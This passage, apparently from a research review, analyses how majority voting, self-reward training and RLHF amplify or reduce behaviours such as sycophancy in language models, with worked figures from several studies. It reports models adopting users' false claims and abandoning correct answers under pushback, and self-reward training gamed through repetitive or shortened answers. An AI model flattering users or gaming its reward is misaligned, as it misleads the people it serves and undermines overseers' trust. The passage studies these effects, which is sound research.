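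Suppose two questions each have two options, and the claim has a push of 3. On the first question, the claim lowers an answer's lead from 2 to −1, and its probability from 88 to 27 per cent. On the second, it lowers the lead from 4 to 1, and the probability from 98 to 73 per cent. Sharpening the model with a power update of a = 2 on the prompts that contain the claim would double these reduced leads to −2 and 2, giving probabilities of 12 and 88 per cent. The model would then give in more often on the first question and less often on the second.

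If the developers sharpened only the plain questions, the original leads would double to 4 and 8. A push that stayed at 3 would then overturn neither answer. So sharpening could make a model more or less sycophantic on the same question, depending on the training prompts. Yao and colleagues found something similar in ordinary post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, so models changed their answers less often even though the claims moved them no less.

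Larger leads gave much less protection once a model had answered and the user disagreed. When the claim came with the question, the post-trained models adopted it on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent, and most gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues also cite experiments in which users overturned more answers by repeating their objections over many turns. These results fit the higher rate of sycophancy that Anthropic found in conversations with pushback.

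### Agreement that develops during reasoning

Agreeing with the user can also become the local majority partway through a reply. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) studied four small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each science question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only those the model answered correctly more than half the time, so the correct answer began with a local majority. They then put each remaining question at the end of a conversation in which the user shared worries or personal stakes and suggested a wrong answer.

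For 509 responses from one of the models, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and generated 20 new endings from that point. A single sentence sometimes lowered the share of correct endings by at least 50 percentage points. In one response about tectonic plates, the model favoured the right answer until it mentioned the tsunami that had destroyed a village in the user's story, after which it favoured the user's suggestion. A sentence with an effect this large appeared in 87 per cent of the sycophantic responses and 13 per cent of the correct ones, usually early in the reasoning.

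The effect of sharpening depends on whether it acts on final answers or on each step. Suppose 55 per cent of responses to a prompt contain a sentence about the user's feelings. Of these, 60 per cent go on to agree with the user, and responses without the sentence never do. Overall, 33 per cent of responses agree, so repeated majority voting on final answers would remove the agreement. If training sharpened each step separately, both the sentence and the agreement that follows it would become almost certain.

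### Voting over several samples

Asking a model the same yes-or-no question several times and taking its most common answer reduces sycophancy if the model gives the sycophantic answer less than half the time, and increases it if the model does so more than half the time. With five votes, a sycophancy rate of 0.30 falls to 0.16, but a rate of 0.60 rises to 0.68.

In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with other remedies, including a five-sample vote. In one set of tests, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B exam questions with hints towards a wrong answer. Voting raised the share of correct answers from 38.1 to 42.0 per cent when the hint was a user's suggestion, the case closest to ordinary sycophancy. When the hint looked like leaked metadata, voting lowered the share from 41.6 to 35.5 per cent. With two other kinds of hint, voting raised the share for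 one and lowered it for the other. These averages could come from a mixture of questions where the hinted answer is the model's most common answer and questions where it isn't, but confirming that would require results for individual questions.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tracked the effect of voting on individual questions, although no user suggested an answer. Two small models answered each of 198 hard science questions at least 64 times. Voting over 64 answers instead of taking one made a correct result less likely on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for the first model, because voting helped a great deal on some of the other questions. Even on the questions where that model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only about half the time.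 So if many samples agree with a user, a developer cannot treat this as a sign that the user is right, and a vote would only reinforce the agreement.

### A learned reward can strengthen a minority behaviour

When replies are classed only as sycophantic or not, neither a power update nor a majority vote can raise the sycophancy rate on an isolated prompt from below one half to above it, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

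Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect on prompts where the user holds a false belief. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with the user, r the learned reward, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let w₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over replies that agree and w₀ the average over replies that correct the user. At the optimum, the new probability of agreement is

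p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀),

which adds log(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds. The direction depends only on which group has the larger average, so agreement can grow on a prompt where it starts out rare. The starting rate does affect the size of the change, again through the factor p(1 − p).

Suppose w₁ is twice w₀. A sycophancy rate of 9 per cent then rises to 17 per cent after one round. If the same ratio holds in later rounds, the rate reaches 28, 44 and then 61 per cent. By then sycophancy is the local majority, and self-distillation would strengthen it.

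Suppose, for example, that the self-reward is the log-probability of a response, and that there is only one agreeing reply and one correcting reply. Then w₁/w₀ equals (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), which is above 1 only when p is above one half, so a minority behaviour can't gain.

In the RLHF account, the bias comes from how people compare agreeing and correcting replies. They may prefer the reply that seems more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user was wrong. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary samples made sycophancy more common, and more samples strengthened the effect. On the other prompts, it made sycophancy less common. The effect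 of the learned reward therefore also varies by prompt, but it depends on which replies the reward model scores higher, not on which replies the original model gives most often.

Human preferences may not be the only source of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its training and found that it gave in to objections that gave no reasons most often after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then lowered the rate. In another family, OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

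*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) also questions whether models are simply seeking approval. Four recent frontier models adopted false claims more often when the claims came from an expert or a lookup tool than when they came from the user. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. A biased reward could still contribute to sycophancy by teaching a model to give users' claims too much weight, whoever reads the reply.

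### Training on one topic affected others

Anthropic responded to its findings with a reward that did not depend on which reply was more common. It wrote synthetic relationship conversations based on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy, and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave. A frank reply can win even on a prompt where most replies are sycophantic, if the pair contains one. If 60 per cent of replies are sycophantic, 48 per cent of pairs contain one reply of each kind, but if 95 per cent are sycophantic, fewer than 10 per cent of pairs do.

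Anthropic then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the other guidance domains, although the new training scenarios were all about relationships.

The three readings of the 9 per cent rate all assume that training on one prompt does not affect behaviour on others. If that were true, training on relationship data would have left the other 88 per cent of conversations unchanged. The wider improvement is only suggestive evidence against this assumption, because many other things changed between the two models and Anthropic did not train a version without the relationship data for comparison.

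Research on models' internals makes this kind of transfer plausible. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads through which a user's opinion changes an answer. In their main test model, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same for open questions as for multiple-choice ones. The overlap was equally large when the user stated the opinion in a second turn or described the preferred answer without naming it, but fell to four when the user only asked "Are you sure?" Training against agreement with stated opinions might therefore carry over to new topics more easily than to objections that suggest no alternative.

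The transfer can also have unwanted effects. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 accepted suggestions from reliable sources only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. On half of the test questions, the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

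## Maths problems tracked one at a time under self-reward

Maths problems test the per-prompt account better than requests for advice do, because researchers can sort a model's solutions by final answer and check which answer is right. If each problem behaved like an isolated prompt, training on a self-reward would make the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, and the number of problems where it favours the right answer would stay the same. Experiments on single problems mostly support the first prediction, but the second often fails when training on one problem affects the answers to others.

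### Twenty-five problems trained separately

He and colleagues took 25 random problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately. This is a small model that has had no training as an assistant. Each run lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training data), which here meant 100 rounds on the same problem. In every round the model wrote eight solutions, and each earned a reward equal to its average log-probability per token:

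r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the solution. He and colleagues call this reward trajectory-level entropy.

They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer and whether the highest-scoring of the eight samples was right. The problems fell into four patterns.

| Pattern | Greedy answer | Highest-scoring sample |
|---|---|---|
| Success amplified | Starts right, grows more confident | Right throughout |
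| Failure amplified | Starts wrong, grows more confident | Almost always wrong |
| Wrong to right | Starts wrong, ends right | Usually right |
| Right to wrong | Starts right, ends wrong | Alternates between right and wrong |

Training changed the greedy answer from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial preference, whether or not it was right. Confidence also grew on the three problems that flipped. With so few problems, the true share that flip could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent.

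The three flips are weaker evidence against the per-prompt account than they seem, because the greedy answer can differ from the answer with the highest reward. Suppose 55 per cent of solutions to a geometry problem begin with an equation and 45 per cent with a diagram. The equation leads to ten different solutions, each with a probability of 5.5 per cent, while the diagram always leads to the same one. Greedy decoding starts with the equation, but the most probable complete solution starts with the diagram. If the solutions are equally long, the diagram solution gets the highest reward, and with enough training the greedy answer changes too. On the two problems where the greedy answer went from wrong to right, the highest-scoring sample was usually right even at the start. He and colleagues did not report how many samples gave each answer, so it is unclear whether the right answer was the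 most common one at the start.

They did count answers in their small check of the convergence theorem, and the leading answer never changed. At the first step, that answer had between 7 and 15 per cent of the samples on each of four MATH500 problems. By step 10 it had 18 to 40 per cent, by step 20 80 to 91 per cent, and by step 50 at least 98.5 per cent on every problem. An answer that starts with only about 7 per cent of the samples can end up with nearly all the probability, provided that no rival starts with more.

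### Training on one problem changes the answers to others

He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each of them separately. After each run they tested it on the two held-out problems whose answers had turned from wrong to right in the first experiment. The favoured answers to the training problems stayed mostly wrong, but the greedy answers to both test problems again turned from wrong to right.

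If training on one prompt had no effect on others, the model's answers to the test problems should not have changed. One explanation is that the model learned a general habit of committing to its most probable solution, and applied it to the test problems too, while the most probable solution to each problem stayed the same. That solution was wrong on the training problems and right on the test problems. He and colleagues interpret the result similarly. Anthropic's reduction in sycophancy also spread to other topics, which suggests that other kinds of habits can transfer too.

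Suppose training on one problem squared the probabilities of the answers to every problem, then rescaled them to sum to 1. On a second problem, the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and three wrong answers have 0.20 each, so the training raises the right answer to 0.57. On a third problem, the right answer has 0.30 and two wrong answers have 0.50 and 0.20, so the same training lowers the right answer to 0.24.

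In the experiment, the habit must have involved more than a lower sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely at a given step, so it doesn't change greedy answers. Sharpening the distribution over complete solutions can change them, as in the example of the equation and the diagram.

The evidence for this reading is thin because He and colleagues chose the two test problems knowing that sharpening led to the right answer on both. A stronger test would include problems where the model's most common answer is wrong, which should stay wrong if the reading is correct. It would also include the problem that had gone from right to wrong, which should do so again. The model may also have learned something simpler, such as finishing its solutions or presenting the answer in the required format. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first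 gains from self-reward to this kind of learning.

A larger experiment leaves the same two explanations open. From DAPO-17k, a training set of about 17,000 maths problems, He and colleagues selected 32 on which the model's most common answer in 64 attempts was wrong and appeared more than 40 per cent of the time. They trained the model on these problems using majority votes over eight answers. In a few early steps, one or two of these majority votes happened to be right. After 100 steps none were, and the model was settling on its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose on two American school competitions, AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2024.

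*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger transfer effect. Majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7 to 65.5 per cent. Training on MATH500 itself raised it to 73.0 per cent, so the AIME problems produced about four fifths of that gain. In tests by He and colleagues, the same model's majority answer was right on only about 37 per cent of the AIME problems. Because training on 30 problems with mostly wrong labels at the start doubled the model's score, it probably did not lack mathematical knowledge. Better formatting and a greater tendency to commit to one solution could both have contributed to the gain.

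### Small and large training sets

If training on one problem changes the answers to others, the number of problems in the training set should matter. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 problems to 16,384. Every run used 32 problems per step for 600 steps, which is 600 passes through the smallest set and just over one through the largest.

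Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while becoming less accurate. He and colleagues repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and training never collapsed on the 32-problem set but always did on the 512-problem set. Training on 40 problems from AMC 2023 was also stable and improved scores on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

They hypothesise that training on a small set of problems changes the model locally, much as memorising a few facts would, while a large set forces changes in its general behaviour. In support, they found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But they measured the divergence on the training problems, so it does not show how much the model changed on other problems.

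The training algorithm may explain this more simply. It compares each sample's reward with the average for its group of eight. Once all eight samples agree, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that problem. This happens quickly with a small set of problems, while a large set still has problems on which the samples disagree.

On the full set of 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with a correctness reward on three benchmarks. Accuracy then fell while the self-reward kept rising. For five self-rewards, He and colleagues varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

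The five rewards failed in three ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made answers shorter and shorter. Two entropy-based rewards, including the one from the 25-problem experiment, led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average score per token. Accuracy declined more gradually under the majority vote and under self-certainty, a reward for next-token distributions that are far from uniform. Short or repetitive answers earn a high reward on any problem, so they can spread across the training set, even to problems where the model's most likely answer was originally neither short nor repetitive.

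The collapse is hard to reconcile with the idea that each problem keeps its own favourite answer. If that were so, majority-vote accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose first favourite was right. Instead, agreement between majority-vote rewards and true rewards fell close to zero within 200 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Agreement near zero means that nearly all samples match the majority answer and are wrong. Two hundred steps cover less than one pass through the training set, so Qwen2.5-1.5B was failing on problems it had not yet trained on. Sharpening that left favourites unchanged could not have caused this, so training must also have replaced right favourites with wrong ones.

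In a deliberately extreme run, He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems once and made 1,024 updates without repeating the vote. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three test benchmarks dropped to zero.

### A wrong majority and an unlucky vote

A vote can produce a wrong label because the model really does favour a wrong answer, or because a small sample happened to miss the right favourite. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right and m the number of votes, which is odd. B is 1 if the model's true favourite is wrong (ρ below one half) and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the vote fails to pick the true favourite. The probability of a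 wrong label is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)·V.

If the favourite is right, U = V, and only bad luck produces a wrong label. If the favourite is wrong, U = 1 − V, and only good luck produces a right one. Wang and colleagues also show that

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²),

so the role of luck shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The table gives the exact probability of a wrong label for two questions that are equally far from an even split.

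| Chance that one sample is right | 1 vote | 15 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| 40% | 60% | 79% | 85% | 98% |

More votes almost eliminate wrong labels on the first question and make them almost certain on the second. (The bound is loose. For 25 votes it allows V to be as high as 61 per cent, but the actual figure is 15.) If 70 per cent of a training set resembled the first question and 30 per cent the second, the share of wrong labels would fall from 46 per cent with one vote to 31 per cent with 101, but no number of votes would bring it below 30 per cent.

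Most maths problems have more than two possible answers. This makes the correct answer less likely to win the vote by chance when the model's most likely answer is wrong, because the remaining votes may go to other wrong answers. The number of votes needed also depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, rather than on how far the top answer's probability is from one half.

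Wang and colleagues compared training on AMC problems with 16, 32 and 64 votes and found that more votes gave steadier labels and steadier gains in accuracy. But with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, almost all the labels were wrong throughout. The samples came to agree with one another almost completely, and accuracy fell to zero.

Taking more samples per problem can make training collapse sooner. When He and colleagues trained on the full DAPO-17k set, training collapsed within 220 steps with 16 samples per problem and within 180 with 32, but stayed stable for a whole pass with eight or fewer. They suggest that a larger sample strengthens the signal from the majority, which speeds up convergence whether or not the majority is right. Wang and colleagues may have seen only the benefit of extra samples because AMC has far fewer problems.

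Wang and colleagues' remedy makes smaller updates on problems where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it addresses only votes that go wrong by chance. A wrong answer with 90 per cent of the votes looks as reliable as a right answer with the same share, and they point out that telling the two apart generally takes information from outside the model.

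### How often the majority is wrong

How often the majority answer is wrong depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, drew 32 samples per question from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The majority answer was wrong on 5 per cent of MATH500 problems, 17 per cent of AMC 2023, 43 per cent of AIME 2024 and 57 per cent of AIME 2025. It was also wrong on 38 per cent of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

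For the two weaker models in Bahuguna's study, the majority answer was wrong on about two thirds of the same questions. When at least three quarters of Llama-3-8B's samples agreed, their answer was right only 29 per cent of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half agreed. Confidence in the final answer was no more useful for choosing between samples. When the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, it was about equally confident in both.

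Stronger models have fewer questions on which their most common answer is wrong, but they still have some. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten. About 60 per cent of their errors stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the question, so sampling more answers would be unlikely to reveal them.

Liao and colleagues also found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so they added an outside check. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it, and solutions that pass get extra votes. This changed the winning answer on 13 per cent of MATH500 problems, 11 per cent of AMC problems and 5 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. The check may have made the least difference on AIME because so few samples there contain a right solution. Training with the checked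 vote gave higher scores than training with the ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In a test on logic puzzles, ordinary majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while training with a logic solver as the check raised it to 78.5 per cent.

### When training changes the majority

Training can also turn wrong majorities into right ones without any outside check. He et al. found that a trained model's accuracy can exceed that of the original model's majority vote, which would be impossible if every problem kept its first favourite answer. On AIME 2024, a vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 37.3 per cent of the time. After majority-vote training, the model's single answers were right 48.9 per cent of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.8 and 68.1 per cent. The test has 30 problems, so these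 gaps amount to about three and a half and five extra problems solved.

Wang and colleagues listed the MATH500 problems that each model's majority vote got right before training, then checked how many the trained model still solved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90 per cent of them and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct nearly 100 per cent. Both trained models also solved some problems that their initial majority vote had not got right.

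The most detailed counter-evidence comes from Canon, a training method proposed by Gkountouras and colleagues. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and Canon selects the most common answer. Among the solutions that reach this answer, it picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Canon gives this solution as a reference to a frozen copy of the model, which then computes next-token probabilities at every point in all 32 solutions. The model being trained learns to match these probabilities without seeing the reference. The frozen copy has extra information, as the teacher does in other self-distillation with a better-informed teacher, but in Canon that information comes from a vote.

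Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the test questions themselves, without their answers, raised its average accuracy on AMC 2023 from 66.0 to 76.5 per cent. On all three benchmarks where Gkountouras and colleagues counted the changes, the majority answer to a problem went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

| Benchmark | Majority right before | Majority right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
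|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 (83 problems) | 83.1% | 85.5% | 3 | 1 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 56.7% | 60.0% | 3 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 62.1% | 64.7% | 13 | 8 |

In total, 19 changes were for the better and 11 for the worse. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Some of the changes may also be sampling noise on questions where two answers were almost tied. The table shows that favourites can change, but it is weak evidence that Canon systematically corrects them.

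Gkountouras and colleagues argue that the gains go beyond sharpening, since sharpening cannot change a model's most likely answer from wrong to right. That is true of an isolated prompt. But because the model uses the same weights for every problem, sharpening on other problems might correct the answer, as the transfer test by He and colleagues suggests.

Canon's gains still depended heavily on the original majority. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and sorted them by whether the majority was right and whether it had at least half the votes.

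| Original majority | Number of results | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, under half the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, under half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

The per-prompt account correctly predicts the direction of the change in three of the four rows. In the third row, accuracy should have fallen but rose slightly. The harmful case in the last row was rare for these models and benchmarks, but would presumably be more common with harder questions or weaker models.

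To find out what the reference solution contributes, Gkountouras and colleagues changed what the teacher read and left everything else the same.

| What the teacher reads | AMC 2023, average accuracy | GPQA Diamond, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| The majority answer only | 69.5% | 47.2% |
| A majority solution to a different problem | 69.9% | 47.7% |
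| The majority solution to the same problem (Canon) | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| A solution known to be right | 76.9% | 62.5% |

The majority answer alone produced about a third of Canon's gain, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning. Majority-vote training scores only whole solutions, but a teacher that has read a worked solution can raise or lower the probability of each step, including steps in solutions that reached a different answer. Without these minority solutions, accuracy on AMC fell to 73.0 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solution alone reached only 67.4 per cent.

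The solution to a different problem raised average accuracy on AMC by almost four points but left majority-vote accuracy at 83.1 per cent, which gives some support to the idea that sharpening transfers while favourites stay the same. On GPQA Diamond, though, majority-vote accuracy rose from 62.1 to 64.1 per cent, so at least some favourites changed there.

It is less clear how Canon turns a wrong majority into a right one when the reference solution contains the wrong answer. Sound steps before the mistake may help the model. Gkountouras and colleagues also drew the training samples at a higher temperature than the test samples, so when the leading answers were nearly tied, the reference may have been right even where the test majority was wrong. Improvement on other problems could also help. Their experiments do not separate these possibilities, but they do show that wrong references limit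 accuracy. With solutions known to be right, majority-vote accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose to 73.7 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent under Canon.

Repeating the procedure brought little further benefit. A second round with new samples and a new reference raised accuracy on AMC from 76.5 to 77.4 per cent, and a third lowered it to 76.4. When the teacher changed along with the student instead of staying frozen, training collapsed within five steps and accuracy fell to zero.

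## Two reasoning styles sorted by type of problem

The overall rate of a reasoning style that recurs across thousands of problems is easy to count but can easily be misread. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built an arithmetic task in which a model had exactly two styles available, each suited to half the problems. Reinforcement learning trained the model to match the style to the problem. After that, the overall share of each style depended almost entirely on the mix of problems.

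### Forward and backward reasoning

The task uses the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 5 gives 2. This system is a finite field, GF(11), in which every multiplication except by zero can be undone. For example, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which wraps around to 1. Each prompt renames the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't simply rely on arithmetic it learned earlier.

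An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result and asks for the starting number. Both types get harder as the list gets longer.

Forward reasoning takes the operations in the order given. Suppose an evaluation problem starts at 7 and says to add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. With ≡ meaning "equal after wrapping around", the forward solution is

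7 + 3 ≡ 10, then 10 + 10 ≡ 9, then 9 × 4 ≡ 3.

Backward reasoning starts from the last operation and undoes each one in turn. Suppose an inversion problem adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and ends at 3. The backward solution is

3 − 1 ≡ 2, then 2 − 3 ≡ 10.

Either style can solve either type of problem, but the mismatched style needs algebra. Solving the first problem backward requires calling the result x, undoing the operations to get 3x − 10 − 3 ≡ 7, and solving for x. Solving the second forward requires carrying x through every operation and solving x + 4 ≡ 3 at the end.

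### Three models with different repertoires

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations, divided about equally between the two types. They made three versions of the training data: one with only forward solutions, one with only backward solutions, and one with a style picked at random for each problem. They then trained each resulting model on 1,024 problems with six to nine operations, rewarding every correct final answer regardless of style. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

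After fine-tuning, all three models solved about 80 per cent of the short problems. The forward-only model solved almost every evaluation problem but only 60 to 65 per cent of the inversion problems. The backward-only model solved almost every inversion problem and 55 to 60 per cent of the evaluation problems. The mixed model chose between the styles at random, so it used the less suitable one about half the time.

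Reinforcement learning then separated the models. The table gives their accuracy on the longer problems.

| Model | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Mixed | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Practice did not improve the single-style models on the mismatched type, where they scored about 11 per cent, barely better than guessing among eleven numbers. The mixed model became accurate on both types. The paper's text gives at least 95 per cent for both, though its figure for inversion is slightly lower. A simple classifier of solution styles showed that the model achieved this by learning to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

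This took about 40 training steps of up to 32 problems each, which is little more than one pass through the training set, so the model can hardly have learned a separate habit for each problem. It must have learned something about the two types of problem, which also explains why it succeeded on problems it had never seen.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection and consider it the main source of the gain. They distinguish it from strategy improvement, or getting better at carrying out a style. The mixed model rose from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent on the long problems. Based on the single-style models' scores, perfect matching of style to problem at the original skill levels would give roughly 68 per cent, and improved skills with a random choice of style would give roughly 54. Selection alone therefore had a larger effect than improvement alone, but about 20 points of the gain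 required both.

Practice on short problems taught the mixed model to select between the two reasoning styles but did little to improve the styles themselves. Its accuracy rose to 91.5 per cent on long evaluation problems, but to only 32.2 per cent on long inversion problems. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result in other tasks. Reinforcement learning mainly moved models towards the reasoning patterns that succeeded most often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed.

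### Why the overall count misleads

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained the mixed model on two other sets, one with 75 per cent evaluation problems and 25 per cent inversion problems, and the other with 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Accuracy was again nearly perfect. The share of forward solutions rose from about half to near 75 per cent on the first set and near 90 per cent on the second, in line with the share of evaluation problems.

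A model would use forward reasoning 90 per cent of the time on the 90-10 set if it always matched style to type, or if it picked forward reasoning nine times in ten on every problem. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has developed a general preference for forward reasoning. The two kinds of model would differ in accuracy, and the next table gives estimates based on the trained single-style models' scores.

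| Evaluation problems in the set | Forward solutions overall | Accuracy if style matches type | Accuracy with the same forward rate on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% | 98% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 83% |

The nearly perfect accuracy therefore rules out a general preference. Another check would be to test the 90-10 model on a balanced set. If the model had learned to match style to type, its forward share should fall to 50 per cent, whereas a general preference would keep it at 90 per cent.

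On the balanced set, forward solutions make up half the total before and after training, so the overall count does not show that their rate has risen from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 on evaluation problems and fallen to nearly zero on inversion problems. On the 90-10 set, the overall share of backward reasoning falls from 50 to 10 per cent, even though its rate on inversion problems doubles.

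Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that selection may also explain why DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, backtracked more often as its training progressed. If backtracking helps on many of the training problems, its overall rate will rise even if the model is only learning when to use it.

How a behaviour is arranged can matter even when its overall rate stays the same. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested this with models that simplify expressions step by step. One model had learned to make certain simplifications in chains, one after another. A control model made them equally often overall but chained them less often. The two models differed in how they developed larger, combined steps during reinforcement learning. The study also found that training could assemble short chains into strategies the original model did not have in finished form. This complicates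 the claim by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that no new reasoning patterns appeared in their experiments.

### When one type of problem affects the other

The mixed model had to keep the two types apart even though it used the same weights for both. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of how a preference for a style spreads. In their simplified model, the probability of style z on a new problem x′ after training is

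π_t(z | x′) ∝ π_0(z | x′) · Π [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π_0(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ),

where the product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and c(x′, xᵢ) measures how far the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. If training doubles a style's probability on one problem, that style gains on every problem with a positive overlap, in proportion to the overlap.

The 90-10 set has nine evaluation problems, which favour forward reasoning, for every inversion problem, which favours backward reasoning. If each problem has equal influence, the model will use backward reasoning on a new inversion problem only if that problem's average overlap with other inversion problems is more than nine times its average overlap with evaluation problems. By this account, the model must have represented the two types very differently. This is plausible because only inversion prompts mention an unknown x.

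Keeping the types apart also required a suitable learning rate. At five times the normal rate, the mixed model's final reward was only 51 to 54 per cent in three of four configurations, compared with 96 to 98 per cent at the normal rate. A model that used one style for everything would score about 55 per cent, so these runs may have settled on a single style, as happened in some earlier studies of solution formats. This is a guess, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues report only the final rewards for these runs.

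Cheng and colleagues also looked for changes of strategy in a larger model on ordinary benchmarks. They compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems, using 16 solutions to each of 240 questions, and had a language model group the solutions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Such a drop can happen without the model's overall repertoire shrinking. In the arithmetic task, the number of styles per problem falls from two to one, but both styles remain in use across the problems.

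After training, 12.7 per cent of solutions used a method that was absent from the original 16 solutions to the same question. Many of these methods were probably rare before training rather than new, since a method with a probability of 5 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of being absent from 16 samples. On one programming question, all 16 original solutions compared pairs of positions directly, so binary search was at best a small minority, but 11 of the 16 later solutions used it.

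### What a self-reward would do

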